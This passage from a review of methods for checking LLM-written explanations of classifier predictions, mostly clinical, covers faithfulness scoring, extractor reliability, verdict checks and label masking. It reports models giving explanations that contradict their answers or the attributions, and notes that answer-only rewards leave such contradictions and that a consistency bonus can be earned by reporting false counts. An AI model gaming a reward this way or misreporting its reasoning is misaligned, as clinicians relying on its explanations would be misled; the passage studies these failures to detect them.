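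- the *sign*, which is +1 if the narrative presents the factor as raising the prediction and −1 if it presents it as lowering it
- the *value*, meaning the figure that the narrative gives for that input, or a blank if it gives none.

A SHAP value for one class has the opposite sign for the other class, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the narrating models to describe every contribution relative to the same class. Clinical text makes this harder because the same wording can describe either sign. "The normal respiratory rate supports the classification" means that the factor lowers the risk if the class is low risk, but raises it if the class is high risk. A checker should therefore define +1 as "raises the predicted risk", whatever the class.

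The extractor can also pick up the wrong number. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) use an extraction prompt that warns the model not to mistake a group average for the person's own value, or the decision threshold for the predicted probability. The second mistake would be easy to make with a sentence such as "at 34%, the risk is well above the 20% cut-off".

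The order in which a narrative mentions factors usually gives their rank, but not always. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a text that listed four factors in the correct order but introduced the last one with "most critically". The extractor ranked that factor second. He and Martens agreed with the extractor, because the phrase misleads readers about what mattered.

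Once the form is complete, He and Martens compare it with the SHAP table using simple rules, without a language model, so each flag identifies a factor and the item that failed to match.

### Scoring rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calculate the same kind of score for each of the three items:

accuracy = m / (n − u)

Here n is the number of factors in the narrative, u is the number of those factors for which the narrative omits that item, and m is the number of matches with the record. Omitted items therefore don't affect the score. This matters mainly for values, because the narrating models were allowed to leave out numbers to keep the text readable.

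He and Martens count an unstated value as correct, which changes the formula to (m + u) / n. Suppose a narrative names four factors and gives values for two of them, one right and one wrong. Its value accuracy is 1/2 under the 2024 rule and 3/4 under the later one. Under the later rule, leaving out values can raise the score, and a narrative with no numbers at all scores 1. Under the 2024 rule, such a narrative has no value score, which avoids a misleading result but leaves gaps in the data. Van den Bulck and colleagues went back to the 2024 rule. Under either rule, the score means little unless it is reported with the number of values the narrative stated.

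The 2024 rule's calculation omits any factor that the narrative cites but the classifier does not use. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found such factors to be rare, but in a clinical narrative an invented factor could be the most important error. A checker should list these factors separately.

Rank accuracy also needs careful reading, because swapping two neighbouring factors puts both in the wrong place and so counts as two errors. In the deterioration case, swapping creatinine (+0.03) and age (−0.04) would halve the score of a narrative with four factors, though their contributions are almost equal in size.

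### How accurate the narratives were

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used three public, non-clinical datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a football team would win a man-of-the-match award, whether a bank customer was a good credit risk, and whether a student would pass. They took 20 cases from each dataset. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large each wrote 60 narratives about the four most important factors, and GPT-4o did all the extraction. The researchers repeated the whole process four times.

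Sign accuracy was between 0.96 and just under 1.00 for every model, and value accuracy was 0.96 or higher. Rank accuracy was lower and more variable, from 0.82 in Llama's worst run to 0.975 in GPT-4o's best. The research team also wrote 60 narratives by hand, which scored about 0.97 on sign and 0.94 to 0.97 on rank. People who knew the task well got the direction of a factor wrong about as often as the language models did.

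These scores depended heavily on the prompt. The main prompt explained SHAP and told the models to convey the order and direction of the factors. With a brief prompt containing the same data, sign accuracy fell to between 0.77 and 0.92, and rank accuracy to between 0.64 and 0.80. The higher scores may therefore not apply to a hospital whose supplier uses a short prompt.

Many narratives can contain errors even when accuracy per factor is high. He and Martens started with 100 narratives that DeepSeek-V3 wrote on five datasets. Average accuracy was 0.90 for rank, 0.96 for sign and 0.99 for value, yet the checker flagged 31 of the narratives for at least one error, including 8 of the 20 about stroke and 5 of the 20 about diabetes. He and Martens had chosen the worst of four batches because they wanted errors on which to test automatic repair, so 31% is probably higher than usual. Some of the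 flags were also false alarms.

### How far to trust the extractor

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested whether the checker would catch errors by shuffling the SHAP values among the four factors before GPT-4o wrote its narratives. The checker flagged all 60 of the resulting texts, which disagreed with the true table. To measure false alarms, they ran the checker on the 60 handwritten narratives. It flagged eight, of which seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle and one was correct. The researchers assumed that the other 52 were also correct, which gives one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

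These results are good, but the test was easy, because shuffling a table usually puts several errors into the same narrative and the checker has to detect only one of them to flag the text. It could perform worse on a narrative whose only error is a reversed sign, which is probably more common in practice. Because of the assumption about the 52 unflagged texts, nobody checked them for missed errors either.

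Vague wording causes many of the false alarms. In one football narrative that He and Martens discuss, the factors appeared in the correct order, but one "slightly" improved the team's chances and the next gave a "minor" boost. Those words don't show which factor mattered more, so the extractor had to guess. A revised version called one factor the "second most impactful" and another the third, and the problem disappeared.

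The choice of extractor changes the scores too. He and Martens ran five extractor models over the same 100 narratives several times. Measured rank accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. Sign accuracy varied less, from 0.94 to 0.97. A small difference in rank accuracy between two narrating models may therefore come from the extractor.

He and Martens also had the five extractors vote, which reduced false alarms for most of the systems but did not eliminate them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narratives, 18 extraction errors remained after the vote. In 14 of them, one or two extractors had been right but were outvoted. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp alone was right in 13 of the 18. Systems that already used it as their extractor mostly did no better with voting, and often did worse, so a developer with one strong extractor may gain nothing by adding weaker ones.

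Van den Bulck and colleagues used an extractor from a company that had made none of the narrating models, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three factors and one missed probability. This hand check is a better test than the one with shuffled tables because the narratives contained whatever errors the models had made on their own.

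### Checking the patient's values

The narratives in these studies concentrate on three or four factors. A clinical summary may mention many more of the patient's details, any of which can be wrong. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) used a language model to turn 1,190 patient records into short clinical reports. Each record had 11 fields, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. The model corrected any errors it found, then extracted the values from each report and converted them back to the dataset's original codes.

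Code compared the two versions field by field. Categories had to match exactly, and numbers had to differ by less than 0.5. The average report matched on 94.6% of its fields, but only 539 reports (45.3%) matched on all of them. Another 596 scored between 90% and 100%, which means one mismatch among 11 fields. So even after a round of correction, more than half of the reports appeared to contain an error. Some mismatches may instead be extraction errors, which the study does not count separately.

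The sample report in the paper shows how a mistake could escape the comparison. It describes a woman with chest pain "classified as type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the paper's list of categories, typical angina comes first and "asymptomatic" comes fourth. An extractor that copied the 4 would record a match, but a doctor reading the report would wrongly believe the woman had typical angina. The extractor should also convert the words to a code, and flag the field if that code differs from the number in the report.

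A single tolerance for every number is also too crude. A tolerance of 0.5 is fine for cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, but too loose for lactate, where 1.7 and 2.1 mmol/L can fall on opposite sides of a limit. For a probability, it would allow 14% in place of 34%. Van den Bulck and colleagues required feature values to match exactly and allowed the predicted probability to differ by 0.01. A hospital could set each field's tolerance to the rounding its staff normally use, and reject any difference that crosses a clinical limit or the tool's cut-off.

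Maliha and Kabir's method checks only the facts about the patient. Their records contained no attributions or classifier risk score, so a report could match on all 11 fields and still give a false account of a prediction.

### What happens when the attributions look wrong

In one experiment in the 2024 study, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the narrating models a false SHAP table. They reversed the order of the four factors and flipped every sign, but left the match, customer or student details unchanged. For example, a false table might show that scoring five goals had reduced a team's chance of the award. The researchers then scored the narratives against the true table.

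A model that faithfully described the false table would get almost every sign wrong by this measure. Based on the ordinary error rate, the researchers expected a sign accuracy of about 4%, but it was 15% to 18% for Mistral Large, 24% to 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 29% to 31% for GPT-4o and Llama. In many cases the models wrote that a factor worked in the opposite direction from the one they had been given.

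Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models' general knowledge overrode the table. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because the models reproduced the false order almost perfectly, with rank accuracy against the true table between 1% and 6%. A reversed sign often looks absurd, while an unusual order of importance rarely does. Other researchers have found the same tendency when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training.

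The pattern in the student data fits that explanation. Across 320 narratives, the models most often changed the sign of the effect for the number of classes a student had previously failed. It is harder to invent a reason why past failures would help someone pass than why, say, a busy social life would. The changes also went in the intuitive direction, but that is weaker evidence because a factor's true sign depended strongly on whether its value was above or below average, which largely determined the direction of any change.

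The resulting text does not look suspicious, so the change can be found only by comparing the text with the record. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable claims by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 isolated sentences to be less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. It did not rise consistently in the narratives based on false tables, probably because the models had made those texts sound as sensible as they could.

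All the manipulated signs in the experiment were false, so a model that reversed one was correcting it. But an attribution can be surprising and still correct, meaning that the classifier really did use the factor that way, as with age and kidney disease in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues. Reversing such a sign would make the narrative false. The test with inverted tables cannot show how often this happens, because those tables contained four surprises at once, while a real table usually contains one or two among ordinary factors.

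### Surprising attributions in real tables

In their student data, He and Martens found a narrative that presented a lack of family support as a disadvantage, although it had raised the student's predicted chance of passing.

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide much better evidence. They had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about credit, employment, school or law school for 400 people, using unaltered SHAP tables. Each explanation covered the three most important factors in the decision. The figures below are percentages averaged over the four datasets.

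| Narrating model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood". The two smallest models misrepresented more than half of the helpful factors this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3%.

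The clearest example comes from data on Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini said the opposite in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. The attributions were genuine, so this answers the question that the inverted tables left open. A small model, at least, can reverse a surprising but correct attribution nearly every time.

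An average over all narratives would hide such a failure, because it affects only people with that particular value. It can also affect one group much more than another. More women than men in the data had one to five years of experience, and GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important factor in 37% of the narratives about women and 70% of those about men. Relabelling younger employees as older left their scores almost unchanged, which suggests that the cause is the values rather than the labels. A hospital should therefore count sign errors for each factor as well as overall, and first check the factors whose attributions would surprise a clinician.

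Some errors had a different cause. For a third of the students, all three of the main factors pointed towards passing, yet the classifier still predicted failure. This can happen when the cut-off is low, and here it was 10%. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described good signs as bad ones. Their narratives cited the records of students who had never failed a class as evidence that they had "faced challenges in the past". Hospitals also often choose low cut-offs, so a patient could be classed as high risk even though the main listed factors are reassuring. An accurate narrative would have to state this, but a language model asked to explain the high risk may invent a reason instead.

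The prompt gave GPT-4o mini each employee's values beside the typical values for successful employees, and the model occasionally reported a typical value as the employee's own. It told employees who had offers from other companies that they had few. The prompt in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* also contains statistics on the whole cohort, so the same error could occur there.

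None of these datasets is clinical, so error rates for clinical narratives may differ. The two strongest models made few errors, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect newer ones to make fewer. But a hospital that runs a small model on its own servers to protect patient data may see error rates closer to those at the bottom of the table.

### Why the verdict needs its own check

The narrative in the invented case read: "This young patient is stable, with a mildly raised lactate. Routine observation is appropriate." An extractor would find two of the four factors:

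| Factor | In the narrative | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Rank 1, lowers the risk | Rank 3, lowers the risk |
| Lactate | Rank 2, raises the risk | Rank 1, raises the risk |
| Respiratory rate | Not mentioned | Rank 2, raises the risk |
| Creatinine | Not mentioned | Rank 4, raises the risk |

Rank accuracy is 0 of 2 and sign accuracy is 2 of 2. The narrative gives no figures, so it has no value score under the 2024 rule and a perfect value score under He and Martens' rule. The only failure is in the order of the factors, which is the least serious kind of contradiction. Whether it counts as a failure is debatable, because the sentence does not claim that age mattered most.

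A better-written narrative could pass every check and be just as dangerous: "The raised lactate is the main factor, followed by the fast breathing, while the patient's age slightly lowers the risk. Overall, the patient is stable and routine observation is appropriate." Rank and sign accuracy are both 3 of 3, but these measures compare one factor at a time and don't check the class, which depends on the sum of all the contributions and on the cut-off.

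Measuring how much a narrative omits helps a little. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that its narratives cover 94.2% of the total SHAP attribution. In the deterioration case, the absolute values of the attributions add up to 0.34, which matches the predicted probability only by coincidence. Lactate and age account for 0.20 of that, so the original narrative covers 59%. This low figure would draw attention to the missing respiratory rate. The rewritten narrative covers 91%, but its verdict is still wrong.

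Checking the stated probability is useful for the same reason and has the same limit. A narrative can state "34%" correctly and still call the patient stable. In the November study, four of five models gave the correct probability in every narrative, and Ministral 14B did so in all but about 10% of the narratives about employees. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not check which class the narratives implied, and they could not have used their extractor as an independent check because they told it in the prompt that the prediction was unfavourable.

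A verdict check should therefore be a separate request to a language model. The model receives the narrative and the class definitions, but not the computed class, the probability or the attributions. It answers "high risk", "not high risk" or "unclear", and code compares the answer with the computed class. A developer can also ask the model what action the narrative recommends and compare the answer with the hospital's protocol. The results should stay separate from the other scores, because in an average, two correct signs could hide a wrong verdict.

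Little direct evidence shows how often the verdict is wrong in this kind of system. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* compared the direction of each narrative with the classifier's risk label. A small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, received the patient's data and the predicted probability of death, but no attributions. Its narratives agreed with the label in 13 of 14 cases when it wrote the explanation in one step, and in 11 of 14 when it worked in four steps, including one for applying clinical guidelines.

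The four-step version stated the wrong verdict in three narratives and the single-step version in one, a difference that could easily be chance. The other scores are more informative because most of them favored the four-step version. It scored 0.76 for its use of guidelines, compared with 0.14 for the single-step version, cited more of the patient's values, and was rated slightly more plausible. A developer who looked only at those measures would have chosen the four-step version despite its additional wrong verdicts.

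## Checking a model that gives both a label and an explanation

When one model produces both the label and the explanation, there is usually no table of attributions to compare the explanation with, so a verdict check is often the only one available.

### Inferring the verdict blind

The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the model's own label from the output, such as a closing line that reads "Classification: 1:death", and keep the explanation.
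2. Give the explanation and the class definitions to a blind judge, or to a program that matches wording to classes. Either one returns a class or "unclear".
3. Compare that class with the one the software stores and displays.
4. Count contradictions as a share of the texts that gave a clear verdict, and report unclear and unreadable texts separately.

The judge's instructions can be short. The prompt in *CLSGen* tells the judge to go by the surface meaning of the text, use no outside knowledge and reply with only a label. Without the ban on outside knowledge, a judge with medical knowledge might substitute its own assessment of the patient for the narrative's. For example, if a narrative described a patient with a very high lactate as doing well, the judge could answer "high risk" even though the narrative implies low risk.

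*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt for a non-clinical task, deciding whether an image conveys a message persuasively. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of explanations by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa 0.99). The sample was easy, though, because a language model had written each explanation to justify a label set in advance. Hedged clinical text will be harder to judge. Both prompts also allow only two answers, so the judge must pick one even when a text is ambiguous.

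A study of code review shows why a check for contradictions should include "unclear" as a separate answer. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models whether code met its requirements and why. GPT-4o then compared each verdict with its explanation. It found 313 explanations from Gemini 2.0 Flash that failed to support the verdict. Of these, 147 contradicted it, and the other 166 were too vague or mixed to tell.

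The direction of the contradictions also differed between models. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, the model rejected the code but gave reasons to accept it. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted the code but described faults. A single contradiction rate would hide this difference. In a clinical setting, the first kind would be a high-risk label with a reassuring explanation, and the second a low-risk label with an alarming one. Jin and Chen's judge received the verdict along with the explanation, so it may have counted some ambiguous explanations as supporting the verdict.

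The share of unreadable explanations should be reported separately because they can change the contradiction rate. Suppose that a third of a model's explanations are unreadable and 5% of the others contradict the class. The rate over all patients could be anywhere from about 3% to 37%, depending on how many of the unreadable explanations also contradict the class.

### One model with two labels

*CLSGen* shows why the checker must use the label the software displays. Its model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, predicts from a hospital discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 or 90 days. It has two output layers, or heads. The classification head is a small network that turns the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into a probability of death, before the model writes any of the explanation. The text head then writes the explanation, followed by its own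 label, "0:alive" or "1:death".

The researchers designed this system after an experiment in which they trained a model on classification alone. After the 11th pass through the training data, the model could hardly write and produced nonsense such as "Pom Pom Pom". But kappa between the text label and the classification head began to fall at the start of training, while the model could still write. A developer who tested only whether the text was readable would have missed this early decline.

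*CLSGen* therefore trains both heads together by minimising the sum of two errors:

total loss = text loss + classification loss

The text loss is low when the model reproduces a sample explanation and the correct label, and the classification loss is low when the classification head gives the correct outcome a high probability. Both losses favour correct answers, but neither compares the two heads, so the heads agree only to the extent that they learn the same thing from the data.

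The sample explanations came from another language model, which had up to five attempts at each discharge note. The researchers kept the first explanation that led to the correct outcome and dropped the note if none did. In the development data for the 30-day task, this filter kept 7,102 of the 7,203 patients who survived but only 164 of the 302 who died. If it removed a similar share of deaths from the training data, the model trained on that data had few examples of how to explain a death.

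On the 30-day task, 99.91% of the outputs for 7,568 test patients were readable. A blind judge inferred a verdict from each explanation, and the verdict differed from the text label in only 0.03% of cases, or about two patients. The judge's test compares two parts of the same text, because the model writes the label immediately after the explanation, and it leaves out the classification head. *CLSGen* presents the result as strong evidence that the explanations match the classification, but kappa between the text label and the head was only 0.61.

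An invented example shows how much disagreement such a kappa can represent. Of 1,000 patients, the head predicts death for 10 and the text for 20, and they agree on 9 of these deaths:

| | Text: death | Text: survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: death | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Head: survival | 11 | 979 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classification head and the narratives agree on 98.8% of patients, mostly because both predict survival for nearly everyone, and kappa is about 0.59. Of the 20 narratives that predict death, 11 contradict the head. If the software displays the head's result, those 11 narratives appear under a prediction of survival, even if every explanation matches its own text label.

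The published figures for *CLSGen* imply a similar pattern. Its precision and recall imply that the head predicted death for 66 patients, 37 of them correctly. Combined with the two kappas, they imply that about 78 texts predicted death, 44 of them for patients the head had also flagged. The other 34 or so (44%) contradicted the head. The more dangerous contradiction is a text that predicts survival for a patient the head flagged, which happened for about 22 of the 66. These counts are calculated from rounded results and could be slightly off, but they imply overall agreement above 99%.

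*CLSGen* also reports an alignment score of 0.984, which means that if one patient's text predicts death and another's predicts survival, the head gives the first patient the higher probability about 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the two heads respond to similar information. But the score only compares rankings, so the heads can still give different classes. For example, a patient with a probability of 0.40 can rank above almost everyone else and still fall below a cut-off of 0.50. Choosing a better cut-off on the development data raised kappa only to 0.62, so a badly placed cut-off explains little of the disagreement.

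The results differed on another task, where the model decided whether a clinical trial abstract supported a claim. Kappa between the text label and the head was 0.87, but the explanation contradicted the text label in 4.8% of readable outputs. Developers therefore need to compare the explanation with the displayed class on their own task. They should also report the contradiction rate for each class, because agreement on the common class can hide failures on the rare one.

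### Four models that read mammograms

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on two collections of breast-screening images, RSNA and EMBED. MedGemma and Lingshu had medical training, while Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 were general-purpose models. Each model had to give an answer, a confidence score for every option and a one-sentence explanation in the same reply.

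Some questions were about breast density, which is graded from A to D. The others were about the BI-RADS category, which radiologists use to report what a mammogram shows and what should happen next. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging, and category 1 means the mammogram is normal.

The researchers used a program instead of a language model to find the verdict in each explanation. It looked for a category named near a term such as "BI-RADS" or "density" and translated standard descriptions into categories, so "almost entirely fatty" became density A. The program gives the same result every time and can process hundreds of thousands of replies with little computing power.

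The program was reasonably accurate on a small sample. A person labelled 120 explanations without seeing the program's output or the correct answer, and the program matched 80.8% of those labels (kappa 0.78). A language-model judge matched 82.5%. On a larger sample of about 8,000 explanations, the program and the judge gave the same label only 70.6% of the time. The figure was 58% for Lingshu's BI-RADS explanations. Most disagreements involved explanations that described a finding without naming a category, where contradictions are also hardest to see.

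The program found a category in nearly all of MedGemma's BI-RADS explanations for the RSNA images but in only 66% of Qwen2-VL's. Nam and colleagues left explanations in which the program found no category out of their accuracy figures and reported how many there were.

They then sorted the readable replies into four groups, according to whether the answer and the explanation each matched the correct category:

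| Group | Answer | Category in the explanation | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | No |
| B | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| C | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Only if the two categories differ |

Group D can include contradictory replies, so these groups do not measure contradiction directly. For example, an answer of BI-RADS 2 conflicts with an explanation that implies BI-RADS 4, but the reply belongs in group D if the correct category is 0. Nam and colleagues describe the RSNA replies as largely coherent because most fell into groups A and D. But group D contained between 56% and 92% of the BI-RADS replies, depending on the model, and an unknown number of those may be contradictory. A direct measure is the share of replies in which the answer and the explanation give different categories, regardless of which category is correct.

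Groups B and C together still give a minimum for the number of contradictions. If a study reports only accuracy, the difference between the accuracy of the answers and that of the explanations gives a weaker minimum. Answers are right in groups A and B, and explanations are right in groups A and C, so the difference in accuracy equals the difference in size between B and C.

On the EMBED images, Lingshu's explanations named or implied the correct BI-RADS category in 57.6% of readable replies, but its answers were correct in only 10.3%. At least 47% of these replies were therefore contradictory. Group C alone contained 54.6%, and the accuracy figures imply about 7% more in group B, which raises the minimum to about 62%. The matching program's errors make this figure uncertain, but they would have to be very large to account for all of it.

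A small gap is much less informative. InternVL3's answers and explanations on the same images were almost equally accurate, at 4.8% and 4.7%, so at least 90% of its replies were in group D, where both the answer and the explanation are wrong. The gap would be the same whether the answer and explanation named the same wrong category in all of those replies or in none of them.

Nam and colleagues interpret Lingshu's result to mean that the model keeps choosing the same wrong category even when its explanation is correct. This interpretation may give the explanations too much credit. BI-RADS 1 was the correct category for 62.1% of the EMBED examinations, so a model that described every mammogram as normal would have been right slightly more often than Lingshu's explanations were.

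The models also changed between 40% and 99% of their answers when the researchers shuffled the options for the RSNA questions and added some fillers. An answer that depends on the order of the options can easily contradict the description beside it. None of the four models did better on BI-RADS than a program that always chose the most common category, so their contradiction rates may not apply to stronger systems.

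### Masking the label words

Checking only whether a model's label is correct can miss a contradiction between the label and the explanation. In one RSNA examination, InternVL3 chose the correct category, BI-RADS 0, but its explanation described a normal breast, which corresponds to BI-RADS 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and chose BI-RADS 1. An accuracy score counts InternVL3 as right and MedGemma as wrong, although only MedGemma's answer follows from its description. InternVL3's label would bring the patient back for more images, but its description implies that she does not need them.

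Nam and colleagues' program counted InternVL3's reply as an agreement. A program that searches for a named category can find the model's label repeated in the explanation and treat it as the explanation's verdict, without testing whether the findings support it. A language-model judge can make the same mistake if the explanation ends with "therefore BI-RADS 0". Removing the label from the end of the output does not prevent this when the explanation repeats it.

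*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) calls it "label leakage" when an explanation gives the answer away directly, and *RORA* (2024) showed that explanations that merely restate the label can get inflated scores. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* also points out that leakage does not make an explanation bad. A clinical narrative should state its verdict clearly, so the label words only need to be hidden during the test.

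In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a model that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a passage and explains why. They trained a simple classifier to predict the model's verdict from the explanation alone. Its predictions were correct 99.97% of the time with the original explanations and 99.82% of the time after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human". The rest of the explanation was therefore almost always enough to recover the verdict.

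The classifier recovered the model's verdict from the masked explanation less often when the verdict was wrong (97.80% of cases) than when it was right (99.87%). A mismatch between the masked explanation and the label could therefore be a reason to recheck the label, although mismatches were rare in both groups.

However, a trained classifier can't replace a reader, because it can learn that a model uses certain stock phrases with one verdict even if those phrases give a person no reason to reach it. Su and colleagues similarly describe their test as a measure of how well the explanation predicts the verdict. To find contradictions that a clinician would notice, a checker should give the masked text to a judge that hasn't learned which phrases the writing model tends to use with each verdict.

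The original text is still needed, because it shows which verdict the narrative states. Running the judge on both versions separates several problems. If the displayed class is "high risk", the results mean the following:

| Verdict from the original text | Verdict from the masked text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | High risk | The stated verdict and the description both match the class |
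| High risk | Not high risk | The text names the right class but describes a different kind of patient |
| High risk | Unclear | The text names the right class but gives little support for it |
| Not high risk | Any | The narrated verdict contradicts the class |

InternVL3's reply is the mammography equivalent of the second row. If "BI-RADS 0" were hidden, only the description of a normal breast would remain, and a judge given the category definitions should answer BI-RADS 1.

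The list of words to mask should include category names, numbers that stand for a class, and obvious variants such as "high-risk patient". The checker should replace the whole phrase, including any negation, with a neutral placeholder, because deleting only "high risk" from "not at high risk" leaves a fragment that could mislead the judge. Words such as "stable" and advice such as "routine observation is appropriate" should stay, because a nurse would infer the verdict from them.

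### Rewarding only the final answer

Contradictions can persist through training because many methods reward a model only for the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, a reply with the correct answer gets the same score whether its explanation supports or contradicts that answer.

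Lee and colleagues tested the effect on four small models that judged whether images were persuasive. They compared models without extra training, models that received a reward for the final answer, and models that learned from sample explanations written to support the correct label. GPT-5 inferred the verdict from each explanation. The table gives the percentage of explanations that matched the model's answer:

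| Model | No extra training | Reward for the answer only | Training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.0 | 96.2 | 99.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 97.2 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 83.7 | 89.6 | 99.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 99.7 |
| Average | 90.3 | 91.8 | 99.1 |

On average, rewarding the answer did not create contradictions, but it removed few existing ones. About 8% of the explanations still conflicted with the answer, compared with less than 1% after training on explanations.

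In one case, the image was meant to warn people not to put flammable items near a gas stove. The model trained only on answers explained why the image was persuasive and then answered "No". This was correct, so the reply would have earned the full reward. Of the 21 contradictory replies in the set that Lee and colleagues examined, 17 had the correct answer.

This version of the training applied the reward only to the words of the answer, so it did not directly affect how the model wrote its explanations. Extending the same reward to the explanation would not solve the problem by itself, because the training would then reinforce a contradictory explanation whenever the answer after it was right.

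Training models on labels alone caused other problems when Lee and colleagues asked them to explain their answers. LLaVA failed to produce an explanation in 86.4% of cases and Qwen in 13.4%. Gemma did write explanations, but only 81.2% of them matched its answers. As in the classification-only experiment in *CLSGen*, a developer who trains a model only to improve its labels may make its explanations worse without noticing.

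Even a very consistent model can be wrong. After the models were trained on explanations, 74% to 81% of their incorrect answers came with an explanation that fitted both the image and the answer, so a verdict check would pass all of these.

*See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from pathology. It studied models that count cells in tissue images and use the counts to answer a question. One existing pathology model, Patho-R1, gave a correct answer that did not follow from the cell counts it had just reported, a mismatch that a reward based only on the answer would not have penalized.

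Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward. A program works out which answer the model's counts imply, and the model earns a bonus if it gave that answer. The rule for turning counts into an answer is fixed, so the check doesn't need a language-model judge. *MedAD-R1* (2026) applies a similar idea to free-text reasoning about medical images, with a reward that depends on whether the reasoning supports the answer and avoids contradicting it.

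Zhang and colleagues' finished model made counting errors in 49% of its correct answers, compared with 85% for the model they started from. That is a large improvement, but the figures measure whether the counts were accurate, not whether they agreed with the answer. The researchers had also trained the model to recognise and count cells. The consistency bonus alone could not have ensured accurate counts, because a model can also earn it by reporting false counts that fit its answer.

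## Recomputing scores and categories stated in the narrative

The CURB-65 narrative from the first section listed three findings worth one point each but ended with "CURB-65 score 2, moderate severity". The scoring rule is public, so ordinary code can detect the error. The same approach works for any score whose points or formula are published.

### Finding the step that failed

The check has four steps:

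1. A language model extracts the inputs, the total and the category that the narrative states, and leaves a blank for anything missing.
2. Code applies the published rule to the stated inputs and compares the result with the stated total.
3. Code applies the published cut-offs to the stated total and compares the result with the stated category.
4. The checker reports which comparison failed.

In the CURB-65 case, only the first comparison fails, so the mistake is in the addition. The category matches the stated score, because 2 points do mean moderate severity. If the stated result had been "score 3, moderate severity", the mistake would have been in the category instead.

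The checker should also compute the category directly from the inputs to show how much the mistake matters. Here, the mistake moves the patient from high to moderate severity. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as in "score 2, high severity", where the category is correct but both comparisons fail.

Checking only the final answer can miss many errors in the steps that lead to it. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) grades the choice of formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o scored 62.7% on final answers and 43.6% under this stepwise grading, according to a survey of results in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026).

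### A cardiovascular score with cut-offs that depend on age

SCORE2 estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. According to *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), it covers people aged 40 to 69 without previous cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and uses age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, and total and HDL cholesterol. *Serum Urate as a Cardiometabolic Risk Enhancer Beyond SCORE2 in Psoriatic Arthritis* lists the cut-offs that the 2021 European guideline applies to the result:

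| Age | Low to moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Below 2.5% | 2.5% to below 7.5% | 7.5% or more |
| 50 to 69 | Below 5% | 5% to below 10% | 10% or more |

Absolute risk rises with age, so a single cut-off would over-treat older people and under-treat younger ones, as *Beyond SCORE2* explains.

The narrative for an invented patient aged 48 reads "ten-year risk 4%, low to moderate". At that age, 4% is high risk, so the category contradicts the number. At 50, the same sentence would be correct. If the formula gave 8% for the inputs in the 48-year-old's narrative, the stated risk would be wrong too, and the correct category would be very high.

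The checker also needs to use the version of the rule that applies. The European Society of Cardiology's *What is new in the 2025 Focused Update* describes a newer lipid guideline that classes a SCORE2 result of 2% to below 10% as moderate risk. Under that guideline, the 48-year-old's 4% is moderate risk.

### How often models contradicted their own numbers

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 30 invented outpatient notes, each in Portuguese and English. The models had to extract the risk factors, estimate SCORE2 where it applied and choose a risk category. The prompt did not include the formula or the cut-offs. SCORE2 applied to 20 patients, giving up to 40 outputs per model.

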